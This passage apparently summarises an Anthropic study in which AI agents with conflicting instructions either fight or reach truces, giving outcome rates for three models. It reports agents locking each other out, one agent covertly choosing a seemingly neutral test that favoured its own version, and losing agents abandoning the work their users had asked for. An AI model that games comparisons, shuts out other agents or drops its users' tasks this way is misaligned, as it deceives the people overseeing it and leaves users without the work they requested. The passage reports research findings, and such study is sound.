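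Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce typically recognised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide. Greater capability did not reliably prevent fighting, since Mythos 5 agents often locked the others out before reaching a truce.

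Some truces also left some users worse off. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the fastest. One agent privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Its version won, and the losing agents accepted the result and gave up the work their users had asked for.
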